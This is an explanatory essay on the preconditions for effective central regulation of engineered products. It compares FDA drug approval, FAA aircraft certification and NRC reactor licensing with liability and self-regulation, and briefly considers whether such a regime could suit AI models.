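# Preconditions for effective central regulation of engineered products

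## How regulators approve drugs, aircraft and reactors

Under central regulation, one public authority sets the requirements for a kind of product and decides whether each product meets them. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this for medicines, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for civil aircraft, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for nuclear power plants. A company must satisfy the relevant agency before it can sell a drug, fly passengers or load reactor fuel. Most industrial countries have similar bodies.

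These regimes are well enough regarded that people worried about a new technology often propose copying one. In 2023, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called for an "FDA-like" regime for artificial intelligence at a congressional hearing, and several think tanks and companies have made similar proposals. Whether such a regime would work depends on what makes the existing ones effective.

### Testing joined to a veto

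*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) calls the core of these regimes approval regulation. The regulator requires a firm to run tests before it takes some further step, such as releasing a product, and then uses the test data to decide whether the firm may take that step.

Many rules contain only half of this. A city that licenses taverns can refuse a license but does not require a trial. A technical standard describes how to build or test something, and a firm can follow it without any official ever deciding on the product. A registration or reporting duty gives the authority information but no power to refuse. Carpenter and Ezell's example is a 2023 executive order, since revoked, that required developers of certain AI models to report test results to the US government but gave it no say over the models' release. A safety label leaves the decision with the buyer. American dietary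 supplements work roughly this way, since the bottle carries a disclaimer and the maker needs no approval to sell the product.

Tying approval to testing changes how firms behave. The regulator usually wants more evidence than the firm would collect on its own, so the firm tests more, and it uses the regulator's preferred methods because otherwise the results won't count. Carpenter and Ezell add that drug companies make most of their money on new products, partly because patents run out, so even a very profitable company will need the FDA's goodwill for its next drug and has a reason not to cheat on this one. They also observe that the system's main cost is the experiments that precede the official decision, which itself costs little.

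Lawyers and economists call regulation before a product's release *ex ante* and regulation after it *ex post*. Approval is ex ante, but all three agencies keep substantial powers after release.

### A drug

A new medicine is first studied in the laboratory and in animals. Before testing it in people, the company must file an Investigational New Drug application containing the animal and toxicity data, manufacturing details, and plans for the human studies. According to *Step 3*, the FDA's public guide to clinical research, a team that includes a physician, a statistician and a pharmacologist then has 30 days to review the application. The team can let the trials begin or impose a clinical hold, for instance because volunteers would face unreasonable risk or the investigators lack the qualifications. Holds are rare, and more often the reviewers send comments and the study goes ahead.

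Human testing then runs in phases:

- **Phase I** takes several months and 20 to 100 people, usually healthy ones. Researchers look for side effects and work out how much of the drug a body tolerates. About 70% of drugs go on.
- **Phase II** takes up to two years and up to several hundred patients who have the disease. It yields more safety data and helps researchers design the next trial, but it is too small to show whether the drug works. About a third go on.
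- **Phase III** takes one to four years and 300 to 3,000 patients. Here researchers try to demonstrate a benefit, and here they collect most of the safety data. Between 25% and 30% go on.

Multiply those rates and about six or seven of every hundred drugs that enter phase I come out of phase III.

The company then submits a New Drug Application, which must include everything from the animal studies to the last trial, plus a proposed label. The FDA's *Step 4* describes the review. The agency can refuse to accept an incomplete application. Specialists each review their own part of a complete application, and a supervisor checks each review. Inspectors visit the trial sites to look for fabricated, altered or withheld data. The agency may put hard questions to an advisory committee of outside experts, which includes a patient representative and hears public comments. A senior official makes the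 decision. If the official approves the drug, the agency and the company settle the wording of the label, which states what the drug is for and how to use it. If the official rejects the application, the company can answer the objections, run more studies, appeal or give up.

The FDA aims to act on 90% of standard applications for new molecules within ten months of the filing date, which falls 60 days after submission, so about a year in all. For drugs that offer a major advance, the goal is six months. In fiscal year 2027, according to the agency's page for its *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments*, the fee for an application that needs clinical data is $4,600,753, a small amount compared with the cost of the trials.

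The FDA's *Advancing Health Through Innovation* (2026) reports that in 2025 its drug center received more than 3,000 requests to begin human testing and approved 46 novel drugs, meaning drugs never before sold in the country. It sent refusal letters for 18 others or for earlier versions of the same applications. Of the 46 approvals, 39 came on the first attempt and 44 came on time. The 2026 count had already reached 46 by October 9, according to the FDA's *Novel Drug Approvals for 2026* (2026). The counts of approvals and refusals understate how strict the process is, because most of the filtering happens earlier, in trials that companies run because they know they will need FDA approval.

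How much evidence drug approval requires is currently in dispute. The statute requires "substantial evidence" of effectiveness. According to King & Spalding's *FDA Signals Greater Flexibility for Single-Trial Drug Approvals* (2026), a law firm's analysis, this means "adequate and well-controlled investigations" from which experts could fairly conclude that the drug does what its label claims. For decades the FDA usually took the plural "investigations" literally and wanted two trials. The second trial guards against false positives. At the usual statistical threshold, a useless drug will look beneficial in one trial about one time in 40, but in both of two independent trials only about one time in 1,600.

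Since 1997, Congress has allowed approval on one trial plus confirmatory evidence, and in February 2026 two senior officials made that the default. In *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, Prasad and Makary (2026) accept confirmatory evidence such as mechanistic science, animal models and data on related drugs. Former FDA leaders objected to how the agency had developed and announced the policy, as Al-Faruque (2026) reported in *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*. In June, the FDA issued a draft guidance for comment, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), marked as not for implementation. King & Spalding explain that, under the draft, a company without strong confirmatory evidence needs a single trial that is "highly persuasive", with a clinically meaningful result and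 a convincing p-value. That would restore some of the protection of a second trial, but there would be no other trial to expose a flaw in the design.

Post-market surveillance is the collection of evidence about a product's harms after approval. For drugs, it includes reports of adverse events, inspections, searches of medical databases and further trials that the FDA orders. The agency can still change an approved drug's label or take the drug off the market. Post-market surveillance works less well than the review before approval. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled 26 of their 85 commitments to do follow-up studies.

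### An airliner

An airliner needs three approvals, one for the design, one for the factory and one for the individual aircraft.

A type certificate is the FAA's finding that an aircraft design, as distinct from any single aircraft, meets the safety rules. Under *49 U.S.C. § 44704*, the agency must issue the certificate once it finds that the product is properly designed and manufactured, performs properly and meets the regulations. The process has seven phases, according to the FAA's *How it Works*, and begins with a briefing at which the manufacturer introduces the aircraft. The two sides then settle which rules apply, and the FAA writes special conditions for any feature the existing rules do not cover. The manufacturer then spends a long period showing compliance rule by rule, through analysis, laboratory tests, ground tests and flight tests. The FAA makes some of the findings itself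 and leaves many to the manufacturer's engineers, who act on the FAA's behalf.

The production certificate covers the factory. The FAA audits the manufacturer's quality system, and a company that passes may build duplicates of the approved design. This saves a lot of work, because the holder can then obtain an airworthiness certificate for each aircraft "without further showing", according to the FAA's *Production Certificates*. Each aircraft needs its own airworthiness certificate to fly legally.

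Approving an aircraft design once makes sense only if the thousandth aircraft built to it is like the first. One very expensive examination can then cover decades of production, and whatever an airline learns about one aircraft applies to the others of its type. When a defect turns up in service, the FAA can order all operators of the type to inspect or repair their aircraft.

The examination takes years. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *14 C.F.R. Subpart B—Type Certificates*, an application for a large transport aircraft stays in effect for five years. A manufacturer that needs longer must apply again or seek an extension, and may then have to meet newer rules. Boeing applied for the 787's type certificate in March 2003 and received it in August 2011. According to Downer (2017), *The Aviation Paradox*, assessing a new jetliner or reactor takes hundreds of highly qualified people several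 years, costs millions of dollars and produces literally tons of paperwork.

### A reactor

The NRC's older procedure has two steps. A utility first applies for a construction permit, submitting a preliminary safety analysis of the plant and a study of the site and the environmental effects. NRC staff review both, and the agency holds a hearing before it decides. The permit allows the utility to build the plant but not to run it. To run it, the utility needs an operating licence, which requires a final safety analysis of the plant as built. The licence lasts up to 40 years and may be renewed.

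This meant that utilities could spend billions of dollars on construction and then learn that the regulator, or a court, had doubts about the design. In 1989 the NRC added a second route, a combined licence that approves both construction and operation before the concrete is poured. Before the operator loads fuel, the agency must still confirm that the finished plant passes the inspections and tests listed in the licence.

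The same reform introduced design certification, the nuclear industry's closest equivalent to a type certificate. The NRC reviews a standard design without reference to any site and approves it by issuing a regulation. A utility that later chooses the design only has to show that its site is suitable and justify any departures from the standard design.

Certification has saved little repeated review in practice, because few plants have been built to a certified design. The NRC certified seven designs between 1997 and 2023, but only one of them, the Westinghouse AP1000, is operating in the United States, in two units at the Vogtle site in Georgia. The owners applied for a combined licence in 2008 and received it in 2012, and the units began commercial operation in 2023 and 2024. The seventh design, a small reactor from the company NuScale, took about six years from application to final rule,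 and NuScale says it spent more than $500 million on the application. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to write rules that cap the review of a new reactor at 18 months. The United States has fewer than a hundred power reactors, of many different designs, which limits what anyone can learn from their operation.

Such agencies cost little to run compared with the industries they oversee. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, studied FDA-style oversight in *Safe before sale* (2023). It reports that Britain's Civil Aviation Authority has revenue of £140 million and over 1,000 staff, and that the country's nuclear regulator has revenue of around £90 million and about 700 staff.

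### Where the powers came from

American drug regulation did not at first require approval. The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 banned adulterated and misbranded medicines, but the government had to find them on the market and prove its case. In 1937 a Tennessee company dissolved an antibacterial drug in diethylene glycol, a poison, and sold it as Elixir Sulfanilamide. More than a hundred people died. Selling an untested medicine was legal, so the FDA acted against the product on the ground that an "elixir" should contain alcohol and this one had none. In 1938 Congress passed a law requiring companies to submit evidence of safety before they sold a new drug, though an application took effect automatically if the agency did not object in time. Congress passed another law in 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, most of them in Europe. It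 also required companies to show that a drug worked, made FDA approval necessary before sale, and gave the agency control over testing in humans. The United States thus took 56 years to require both testing and approval, and the science of clinical trials developed over the same period.

Aircraft certification began almost at the start of the aviation industry. The Air Commerce Act of 1926 created an Aeronautics Branch in the Department of Commerce, and the National Academies trace the present certification process of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to that law. Much of the young industry wanted the law because passengers and insurers were wary of flying. The branch issued the first type certificate in March 1927, for a small biplane. In 1956, two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people aboard. Two years later, the Federal Aviation Act brought safety rules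 and air traffic control under a single Federal Aviation Agency, which became the FAA in 1967.

Unlike drugs and aircraft, nuclear power had a regulator before it had an industry. After the Second World War the US government held a monopoly on reactors. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies own and run them, but only under a licence from the Atomic Energy Commission, so companies have always needed approval before building a power reactor. The commission also had the job of promoting nuclear power. Critics thought it could not do both honestly, and in 1974 Congress split it up and gave the licensing to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

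### What counts as effective

Central regulation is effective when it lets few dangerous products through, blocks or delays few good ones, and gets its rules obeyed. An agency can do very well on one of these and badly on another. For example, if the FDA approved nothing, it would let no dangerous drugs through but would block every good one.

The first two goals conflict when a regulator changes only how much evidence it demands, because more trials catch more bad drugs but keep good ones from patients for longer. People harmed by a bad drug can often be identified and counted, while people who died waiting for a good one mostly go uncounted, though the industry tries to draw attention to them. An agency can sometimes reduce one error without increasing the other. BIO (2026), the biotechnology companies' trade association, recalls that in the late 1980s the median FDA review took 29 months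 and over 70% of new medicines reached the market abroad first. In 1992 Congress let the agency charge companies fees and use the money to hire reviewers. The FDA reports that by 2025, 70% of its novel drugs won approval in the United States before any other country. The fees are unlikely to explain the whole reversal, but it suggests that part of the old delay came from a shortage of staff and did not make drugs safer.

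Drug, aircraft and reactor companies mostly obey their regulators, so it is easy to overlook that regulation depends on obedience. If companies all evaded a rule, it would not protect anyone, however well the agency judged the products submitted to it.

A good safety record alone doesn't show that regulation works. The FAA certifies airliners and they crash very rarely, but certification may not be the reason. Airlines and manufacturers also lose customers and lawsuits when aircraft crash, and pilots and mechanics have their own professional standards. Downer argues that no set of tests and calculations could establish, before an aircraft enters service, the level of reliability that regulators require. He argues that jetliners reach it anyway because manufacturers change their designs slowly and learn from an immense record of flights. If he is right, formal assessment gets credit for reliability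 that came from experience. He thinks the record for reactors can't settle the matter even in principle, because there are too few reactors and they differ too much. Carpenter and Ezell are also careful not to claim that approval regulation is the best or most efficient policy, even for drugs. Showing that a regulator made the difference requires a comparison with the years before the law, with another country, or with a similar product that the rules didn't cover.

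Carpenter and Ezell's work on drugs and Downer's on aircraft suggest five conditions that help make central regulation effective. First, the product has clear boundaries, so everyone can tell what an approval covers (the regulated unit) and when a changed version needs a new one. Second, tests resemble real use closely enough, in the respects that matter, to predict how the product will behave. Third, designs change in small steps, so service experience (the record of how earlier versions performed in real use) still applies to the latest version. Fourth, the regulator can see who is developing and testing what, and knows enough to judge a company's claims for itself. Fifth, when an approved product turns out to be dangerous, or someone sells an unapproved one, the authorities can find it and stop its use.

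## When a central regulator does better than liability or self-regulation

People injured by a product can usually sue the company that made it. A company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to prevent it. This system, called liability, requires no regulatory agency or application for approval, and it leaves safety decisions to the people who know the product best. The case for central regulation therefore depends on the harms that lawsuits and companies' own caution fail to prevent.

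### Where lawsuits fall short

Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, argued that the choice between courts and regulators depends on four factors: whether the firm or the regulator knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for all the harm it might do, whether its victims would sue, and what each system costs to run.

The logic is easiest to follow in a companion paper, Shavell (1983), *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*. A firm spends an amount x on care, and p(x) is the probability of an accident, which falls as x rises. The accident does harm h. Society wants the level of care that minimises

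x + p(x) × h,

the cost of precautions plus the expected harm. A firm that fears only lawsuits minimises something else:

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y),

where q is the chance that victims sue and y is everything the firm owns. The firm can't lose more than it has, so the smaller of h and y is what counts. If victims always sue and the firm can always pay, the two expressions are identical, and a regulator could only make things worse.

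If a firm worth $1 billion causes $100 billion of harm, it can pay for at most 1% of the damage before going bankrupt. A $50 million safety measure that cut the chance of such an accident by 0.1 percentage points would prevent $100 million in expected harm, twice its cost, but would save the firm only $1 million in expected liability payments. A firm that cares only about money won't buy it. If victims would sue only half the time, that saving would fall to $500,000.

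*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005) describes several ways to deal with firms that can't pay for the harm they cause, without creating an approval agency. The state can require firms to hold a minimum of assets, though this shuts out some small firms whose activities are worth the risk. It can require insurance, which works well if insurers can observe a firm's precautions and charge careless firms more. If they can't, insurance makes matters worse, because the firm no longer stands to lose even its own money. The state can also tax the expected harm. A firm with $100,000 could never pay for $1 million of harm, but if the harm has a 1% chance of happening, the firm can pay a tax of $10,000. But someone has to estimate that 1% before any accident, and estimating such risks is much of what a safety regulator does.

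Regulation's weakness in the model is that the regulator can't see how much risk each firm poses, so it has to set one standard for all of them. The best single standard is the level of care that suits the average firm, which makes safe firms spend too much on care and lets dangerous ones spend too little. Regulation does better than liability when firms are poor or hard to sue, or when they all pose about the same risk. In many cases the best policy is to use both. The regulator can then set a lower standard than it would under regulation alone, because the fear of lawsuits pushes the more dangerous firms to exceed it. If the threat of lawsuits is very weak, the standard has to be as high as it would be under regulation alone.

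Liability costs less to administer than regulation, because courts do nothing until somebody is hurt, while an agency reviews safe and dangerous products alike. *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts* therefore recommends liability for very improbable events. That advice is sensible for rare accidents of ordinary size, but not for a rare catastrophe, which would bankrupt the firm.

This theory fits drugs, aircraft and reactors to different degrees. With drugs, the main problem is that patients often can't tell what harmed them. In 2004 Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx after a trial found twice as many heart attacks and strokes among people taking it as in the control group. *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (Carpenter and Ting, 2007) reports that an FDA epidemiologist attributed 27,000 to 55,000 deaths over the preceding years to the drug. Heart attacks are common, and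 hardly any of the families could have traced one to a painkiller. Thousands of people sued once the trial result was public, and in 2007 Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the claims. Liability worked in the end, but it needed evidence from a clinical trial.

Central regulation suits nuclear reactors better than liability does because an accident could do so much harm. Congress has capped the American nuclear industry's liability for an accident since 1957, so the industry would not have to pay for all the harm from a large enough one.

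Airliners fit worst, because nobody overlooks a crash, investigators usually find the cause, and the manufacturer and its insurers can usually pay. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009), in *Litigation and Regulation*, make the objection more generally, noting that many regulated firms are large and able to pay for the harm they do. They base the case for regulation on the errors of courts instead. If verdicts are unpredictable, firms will avoid some useful activities, and a safety standard that a firm can meet in advance removes part of that risk. In an extension of Shavell's model, regulation can also help because the authority may know something about a risk common to all firms that no single firm knows. For example, the FAA receives defect reports from every American airline, while any one airline sees mostly its own.

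### Self-regulation and rules about management

Firms also have their own reasons to be careful. Coglianese and Lazer (2003) observe in *Management-Based Regulation* that a food company known to make people ill won't stay in business long, but they doubt that this incentive is enough. The firm's interest only partly overlaps with the public's, and managers may never find even those precautions that would pay for themselves, because looking costs money and the expected gain to the firm is small.

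A regulator must decide what kind of rule to write. It can prescribe a technology, such as a particular valve or filter. It can prescribe a result, such as a maximum exposure to a chemical, and let firms work out how to achieve it. Or it can require firms to study their own hazards, write a plan to control them, and carry it out, an approach Coglianese and Lazer call management-based regulation.

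Under their scheme, the choice of rule depends on two facts about an industry. If firms are alike and their methods change slowly, one technical rule can suit them all. If the regulator can easily measure results, it can prescribe the result. If firms differ and results are hard to measure, neither kind of rule works well, and the regulator has to regulate how firms manage risk instead.

American meat inspection shows how an industry can come to write its own safety plans under government oversight. By law, government inspectors in the plants examined carcasses by sight and smell. They couldn't detect bacteria that way, and production was getting faster and more varied. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture therefore required each plant to draw up a plan. The plant charts its process, lists what could go wrong at each stage, and identifies where it can eliminate or reduce each hazard. For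 each of these points, it sets a limit, often a temperature, and decides how often to check it and what to do if the limit is breached. The plant doesn't need approval for the plan beforehand, but inspectors can examine the plan and the records and take their own samples. A plant that ships contaminated meat breaks the rules whatever its plan says.

Coglianese and Lazer drew their cases from food, chemical accidents and pollution. Drugs, aircraft and reactors fit into their scheme roughly as follows.

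| Product | Can the regulator measure the result? | Are firms and designs alike? | What the rules mainly prescribe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | Yes, in trials on a sample of patients | No, every molecule is different | A result: evidence of benefit and acceptable safety |
| Airliners | Partly. Tests can measure how a part or system performs, but not the crash rate of a new design | Largely, and they change slowly | Design features and test results |
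| Reactors | No, serious accidents are too rare | Partly. Most are water-cooled, but details vary | Design features and operating procedures |
| Meat and poultry | Poorly, because contamination is hard to detect | No, plants and processes vary | The firm's own plan for controlling hazards |

The real regimes are more mixed than the table. The FAA's audits of aircraft factories, for example, enforce a rule about management.

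Management-based rules are the closest of the three to self-regulation and share its main defect, which is that a firm that doesn't want to spend money on safety can write a good plan and neglect it. A Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals required firms to plan reductions but not to carry out the plans. The regulator also has to judge whether a firm's management is good, which is a vaguer question than whether it has installed a valve. Some current proposals for AI are management-based, largely because AI developers differ and the results that matter are hard to measure.

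Approval regulation is another option when the regulator can't measure a product's results cheaply. The regulator requires the firm to measure them before it can release the product.

### Why a veto makes firms test

Carpenter and Ting modeled this arrangement mathematically. A firm has a product of unknown quality and a private estimate of that quality from its early research. The regulator knows only how common good and bad estimates are. The firm may run up to two experiments, each of which costs money and publicly succeeds or fails. At any stage it can give up or submit the product to the regulator, which approves or refuses it. The regulator's standard is higher than the firm's, since the firm would be willing to sell a mediocre product.

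Suppose, consistent with the model's assumptions, that a promising product starts with an estimated success rate of 40% and a weak one with 30%, and that each estimate carries the weight of ten earlier trials. The regulator wants at least 41%. One successful experiment raises the promising product from 4 in 10 to 5 in 11, about 45%. The same result raises the weak one from 3 in 10 to 4 in 11, about 36%, so it needs a second success to reach the threshold, at 5 in 12, or just under 42%.

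The regulator's veto makes the firm pay for experiments it would otherwise skip, because neither product can be approved untested. Without the veto, the firm would sell either product at once and save the cost of testing.

An application backed by one success is the hard case for the regulator, because the firm knows whether the product is more likely to be promising or weak and the regulator doesn't. When weak products are common enough to worry about, the regulator's best strategy is to refuse some of these applications, just often enough that firms with weak products don't always apply. It will sometimes refuse a product it would have wanted and sometimes approve one it wouldn't. It would avoid both mistakes if it knew what the firm knew and could run its own experiments. The veto reliably keeps the worst products from being submitted, but products just below the standard are much harder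 to screen out.

The authors checked some of the model's predictions against FDA records. Of 16,723 drugs with reliable data on human testing, companies had submitted only 2,789 for approval, though some of the rest may still have been in development. To identify mistaken approvals, the authors looked for drugs that later needed serious new warnings or that another rich country took off the market. These made up about 6% of the 1,071 drugs in the second sample. The model predicts that, among larger companies, greater size goes with more mistaken approvals when development is short and fewer when it is long. The data support the prediction for long development fairly well. Support for the short-development prediction is weaker, because the only statistically significant result in its favour rests on 18 drugs.

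### Why waiting has value

A regulator that has seen some evidence can decide now or ask for more. In *Protection without Capture*, Carpenter (2004) treats this as an optimal stopping problem, a choice of when to stop gathering information and take a step that is hard to reverse.

In his model, the regulator watches harm accumulate in trials. The total reflects the drug's true danger plus random noise, so the estimate improves with time. If s is the regulator's initial uncertainty (a variance) and σ² measures the noise, the uncertainty left after time t is

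1 / (1/s + t/σ²).

When s and σ² both equal 4, each year of testing reduces uncertainty by less than the year before. Uncertainty falls from 4 to 2 in the first year, then takes two more years to fall to 1.

Carpenter shows that the regulator should approve a product only when its estimated benefit exceeds its estimated danger by some margin, because approving gives up the chance to learn something that would have changed the decision. This margin should be large at first and shrink towards zero as the uncertainty does.

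A hypothetical drug shows how much testing before approval can matter. The drug is equally likely to save 1,000 lives over ten years or to cause 800 deaths, so approving it today has an expected gain of 100 lives. A one-year trial would show whether the drug is good or bad. If it is good, patients lose a year's benefit and the drug saves 900 lives. If it is bad, nobody takes it. The expected gain from waiting is therefore 450 lives, compared with 100 from immediate approval.

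That comparison assumes that approval is final. Suppose the regulator could approve the drug today, learn just as much from a year of ordinary use, and then withdraw it completely if it turned out to be bad. A bad drug would take 80 lives in that year, so the expected gain would be half of 1,000 minus half of 80, or 460, and waiting would no longer be the better choice. The value of testing before release therefore depends a good deal on how well the regulator can detect harm and recall the product afterwards. Carpenter assumes that the regulator can't undo the damage to its reputation, since by the time a drug has done enough harm to justify a recall, everyone knows that the regulator made a mistake.

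The regulator Carpenter describes also responds to pressure. It approves drugs faster when a disease has many sufferers, when they are well organised, and when they have no other treatment. His clearest example is AIDS drugs. The regulator also approves faster when it already knows the company, because it starts with less uncertainty. Up to a point, this holds even if the company has a poor safety record. Large firms therefore get quicker decisions even from an agency that doesn't favour them. On Carpenter's argument, the success of large firms under a regulator isn't enough to show that industry has captured it, though people often draw that conclusion.

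A veto is not always best. Henry and Ottaviani (2019), in *Research and the Approval Process*, compare arrangements that give different parties the power to decide. Their benchmark is a single statistician who collects observations one at a time, counts everyone's gains and losses, and stops when another observation isn't worth what it costs. They find that if research is expensive enough, society does best to leave the decision to the firm. A regulator that doesn't pay for the research can easily demand too much of it.

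Carpenter and Ting also assume that the regulator sees every experiment, but a real company may know things about its trials that the agency doesn't. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2014), an earlier version of the other model, lets firms withhold information.

### Bad approvals and lost drugs

Vioxx is a standard example of a mistaken approval, and the standard example of the opposite error is beta-blockers, heart drugs that reached American patients years after they reached Europeans. William Wardell, a physician and critic of the FDA, estimated that the delay of one beta-blocker caused more than 10,000 American deaths a year. Carpenter and Ting call the estimate plausible, but they note that he used no rigorous statistical method and say they know of no replication.

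Researchers can measure delay by comparing approval dates in different countries, but they cannot directly observe the drugs that companies never develop because the trials would cost too much. The economist Sam Peltzman tried to count such drugs in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), which studied the 1962 law that made companies prove that their drugs work. Companies introduced about 40 new drugs a year in the United States before the law and about 16 a year after it. Peltzman used earlier market trends to estimate how many would have appeared without the law, attributed the shortfall to the law, and concluded that it had cost patients considerably more than it saved them.

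Critics pointed out that the number of new drugs had started to fall before 1962 and that it fell in other countries too. Thalidomide had frightened companies and doctors everywhere, and chemists may have used up the easier discoveries. A simple count also gives a useless drug the same weight as a breakthrough, although the law's purpose was to keep useless drugs off the market. *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, by Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas (1978), addressed some of these objections by comparing the United States with Britain. New drugs per dollar of research fell in both countries, but further in the United States. Carpenter cites later work by Thomas, which found that small firms cut back more than large ones. The law probably reduced the number of new drugs, though by less than Peltzman thought. There is much less evidence about how many good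 drugs patients lost.

In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2019), Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat calculated how strict the FDA should be for different diseases. They weighed the harm from approving a useless drug with side effects against the harm from rejecting one that works, using American data on the death and disability each disease causes, and looked for the threshold with the least expected harm. At the usual threshold, a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of passing a trial. For pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and had no good treatment, the best threshold was between 23.9% and 27.8%. For prostate cancer, which is much less deadly, it was between 1.2% and 1.5%. By their estimates, the FDA's usual threshold is far too strict for some diseases and somewhat lax for others.

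The argument for treating deadly diseases differently is strong, and the FDA already does so to some extent. Since the 1990s, it has accepted indirect signs of benefit for drugs against HIV and other life-threatening illnesses. The exact figures deserve less confidence, because a looser threshold would change which drugs companies bring forward. If a worthless drug would earn $1 billion once approved and its trial costs $50 million, the company won't run the trial at a threshold of 2.5%, where the expected revenue is $25 million, but will at 25%, where it is $250 million. The agency would then face many more worthless drugs than the calculation allowed for, so the best threshold would be stricter than the one calculated.

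### The knowledge objection

A central authority may be unable to learn enough to make such decisions at all. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that much of the knowledge an economy depends on is scattered among millions of people, who each know their own circumstances and could never pass all they know to a planner. Prices coordinate these people without anyone having to collect that knowledge. Hayek's argument was about economic planning, but it also applies to product approval. A company's engineers know its product better than any official does, and patients know best how much risk they would accept for a chance of relief. A version of this problem appears in Shavell's model, where a uniform standard is too strict for some firms and too lenient for others.

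Hayek's argument about scattered knowledge doesn't apply to much of what a drug regulator needs to know, because nobody knows it until someone runs a large trial. Before then, even the company doesn't know whether its drug works. Patients and doctors can't work it out by pooling their experience, since people recover or die for many other reasons. A company has little reason to pay for a trial that might ruin its own product. Carpenter and Ezell add that the results of required trials go into the drug's label, so doctors can use them too. The official decides only whether the drug may be sold, while doctors and patients, who have the local knowledge that Hayek cared about, still decide who takes it.

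This reply answers the objection about products better than the one about patients. When the agency refuses a drug, it refuses it for everyone, including dying patients who would gladly have taken the chance, and no trial can measure how much risk they ought to accept. The reply also depends on having a test that predicts how the product will behave in use. Without one, a duty to test produces only paperwork. If the company can change the product after testing, the results may describe a version that is no longer on sale.

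## A product with clear boundaries

The first of the five conditions is that everyone can tell what an approval covers, including when two items count as the same product and when a changed product needs a new approval. Carpenter and Ezell also put this condition first in their list of what drug approval depends on, and they observe that the regulated unit is the molecule even more than the firm.

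### Few, finished and alike

"Clear boundaries" can refer to three properties that are easy to confuse. There may be few enough products for officials to review each one. A product may be finished by the time the firm tests it, so that customers get what was tested. Or its copies may be alike, so that tests on a few of them hold for the rest. A product may have some of these properties but not others. A dam is finished when it fills, but it has no copies. A website may be the only one of its kind but never be finished, because its owners keep changing it.

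| Product | Few enough to review one by one? | Finished when tested? | Copies alike? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small-molecule drug | Yes | Yes | Yes, within narrow limits |
| Biological drug | Yes | Mostly, but makers adjust the process | Roughly |
| Medicine mixed by a pharmacist | No | Usually nobody tests it in patients | No |
| Airliner | Yes | Mostly, but makers alter the design | Yes, until airlines modify them |
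| AI model file | Only the most capable ones | Yes, until someone modifies it | Yes, exactly |
| Online AI service | Only the largest ones | No | Not always, even on the same day |

An agency with too many products to review can limit its reviews to the riskiest ones or license the people who make them. If products keep changing, the agency needs a rule for when a changed product counts as a new one. If copies of a product differ, someone has to inspect the factory or every item that leaves it.

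AI models are an odd case. Two copies of a model file are more alike than any two pills, but many of the more than two million models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them, are altered versions of others.

### Which evidence counts together

Regulators also need to know which products are the same so they can tell which evidence to pool. Suppose 3,000 patients take a drug and none of them suffers liver failure. If the true risk is p per patient, the chance of seeing no cases is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 1 in 1,000. The regulator can therefore be fairly confident that the risk is lower than that. Now suppose the patients had taken three different formulations, 1,000 patients each. For any one formulation, the regulator could be equally confident only that the risk is below about 1 in 333.

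Pooling the records of different versions can also hide a danger. If one of ten equally popular versions harms 1 patient in 100 and the others harm nobody, the combined record shows a risk of 1 in 1,000.

Carpenter and Ezell argue that thousands of patients' experiences with a drug or hip implant can be combined only if the patients received comparable products. They expect combining reports to be harder with AI. When someone reports a fault in one AI system, the regulator has to work out which other systems share it, which becomes more difficult as the variants multiply.

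### Boundaries made by law

Carpenter and Ezell note that in drug regulation, the law partly defines the regulated unit, through categories such as "new molecular entity". Under FDA rules, a drug belongs in that category if the agency has never approved its active part, which excludes whatever makes the substance a salt or an ester. A different salt of an approved drug is therefore a chemically different substance but not a new molecular entity. Its maker still needs approval but can rely on some of the evidence about the original drug.

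On March 23, 2020, insulin stopped being an ordinary drug under American law and became a biological product, because Congress had chosen that date ten years earlier. The insulin itself did not change, but companies that wanted to sell copies had to follow a different procedure.

So a product without an obvious natural boundary can still be regulated, since lawmakers can draw one. But they can't make the things inside it behave alike. A category is useful for approval only if the regulator can learn something about the next member from evidence about an earlier one.

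### Copies and changes

A generic drug is about the easiest case. It copies a medicine whose patents no longer keep competitors out, and since 1984 its maker has not had to repeat the original trials. The maker must show that the copy has the same active ingredient, strength and form, and that it is bioequivalent, meaning it delivers the drug into the blood in about the same amount and at about the same speed.

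In a typical study, a few dozen healthy volunteers take the generic and the original at different times. Researchers measure each volunteer's total exposure to the drug and its peak concentration, then divide the generic's average for each measure by the original's. The 90% confidence interval for each ratio must lie entirely between 80% and 125%. These limits are symmetric as ratios, because if one product delivers 80% as much as another, the other delivers 125% as much as the first.

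With 24 volunteers and typical variation, the interval runs from about 9% below the measured ratio to about 10% above it. A generic with a measured ratio of 95% has an interval of 86% to 105% and passes. One with a ratio of 88% has an interval of 79.8% to 97% and fails, although 88% is well inside the limits. If the company had recruited 48 volunteers and measured 88% again, the interval would have been 82% to 94%, and the product would have passed.

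The rule does not allow a generic to contain 20% less of the drug, though people sometimes read it that way. FDA scientists reviewed 2,070 of these studies and found that total exposure differed by about 3.6% on average between generic and brand-name drugs. The method works because a molecule does the same thing in the blood whichever factory made it, so one or two measurements can stand in for all of a drug's effects.

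That shortcut is much less reliable for biological drugs, which come from living cells. An antibody drug has around 20,000 atoms, compared with 21 in aspirin. The cells also attach sugar chains to it in varying patterns, so a single vial holds a mixture of slightly different molecules. No laboratory can describe the mixture completely, so regulators define the product partly by how the company makes it.

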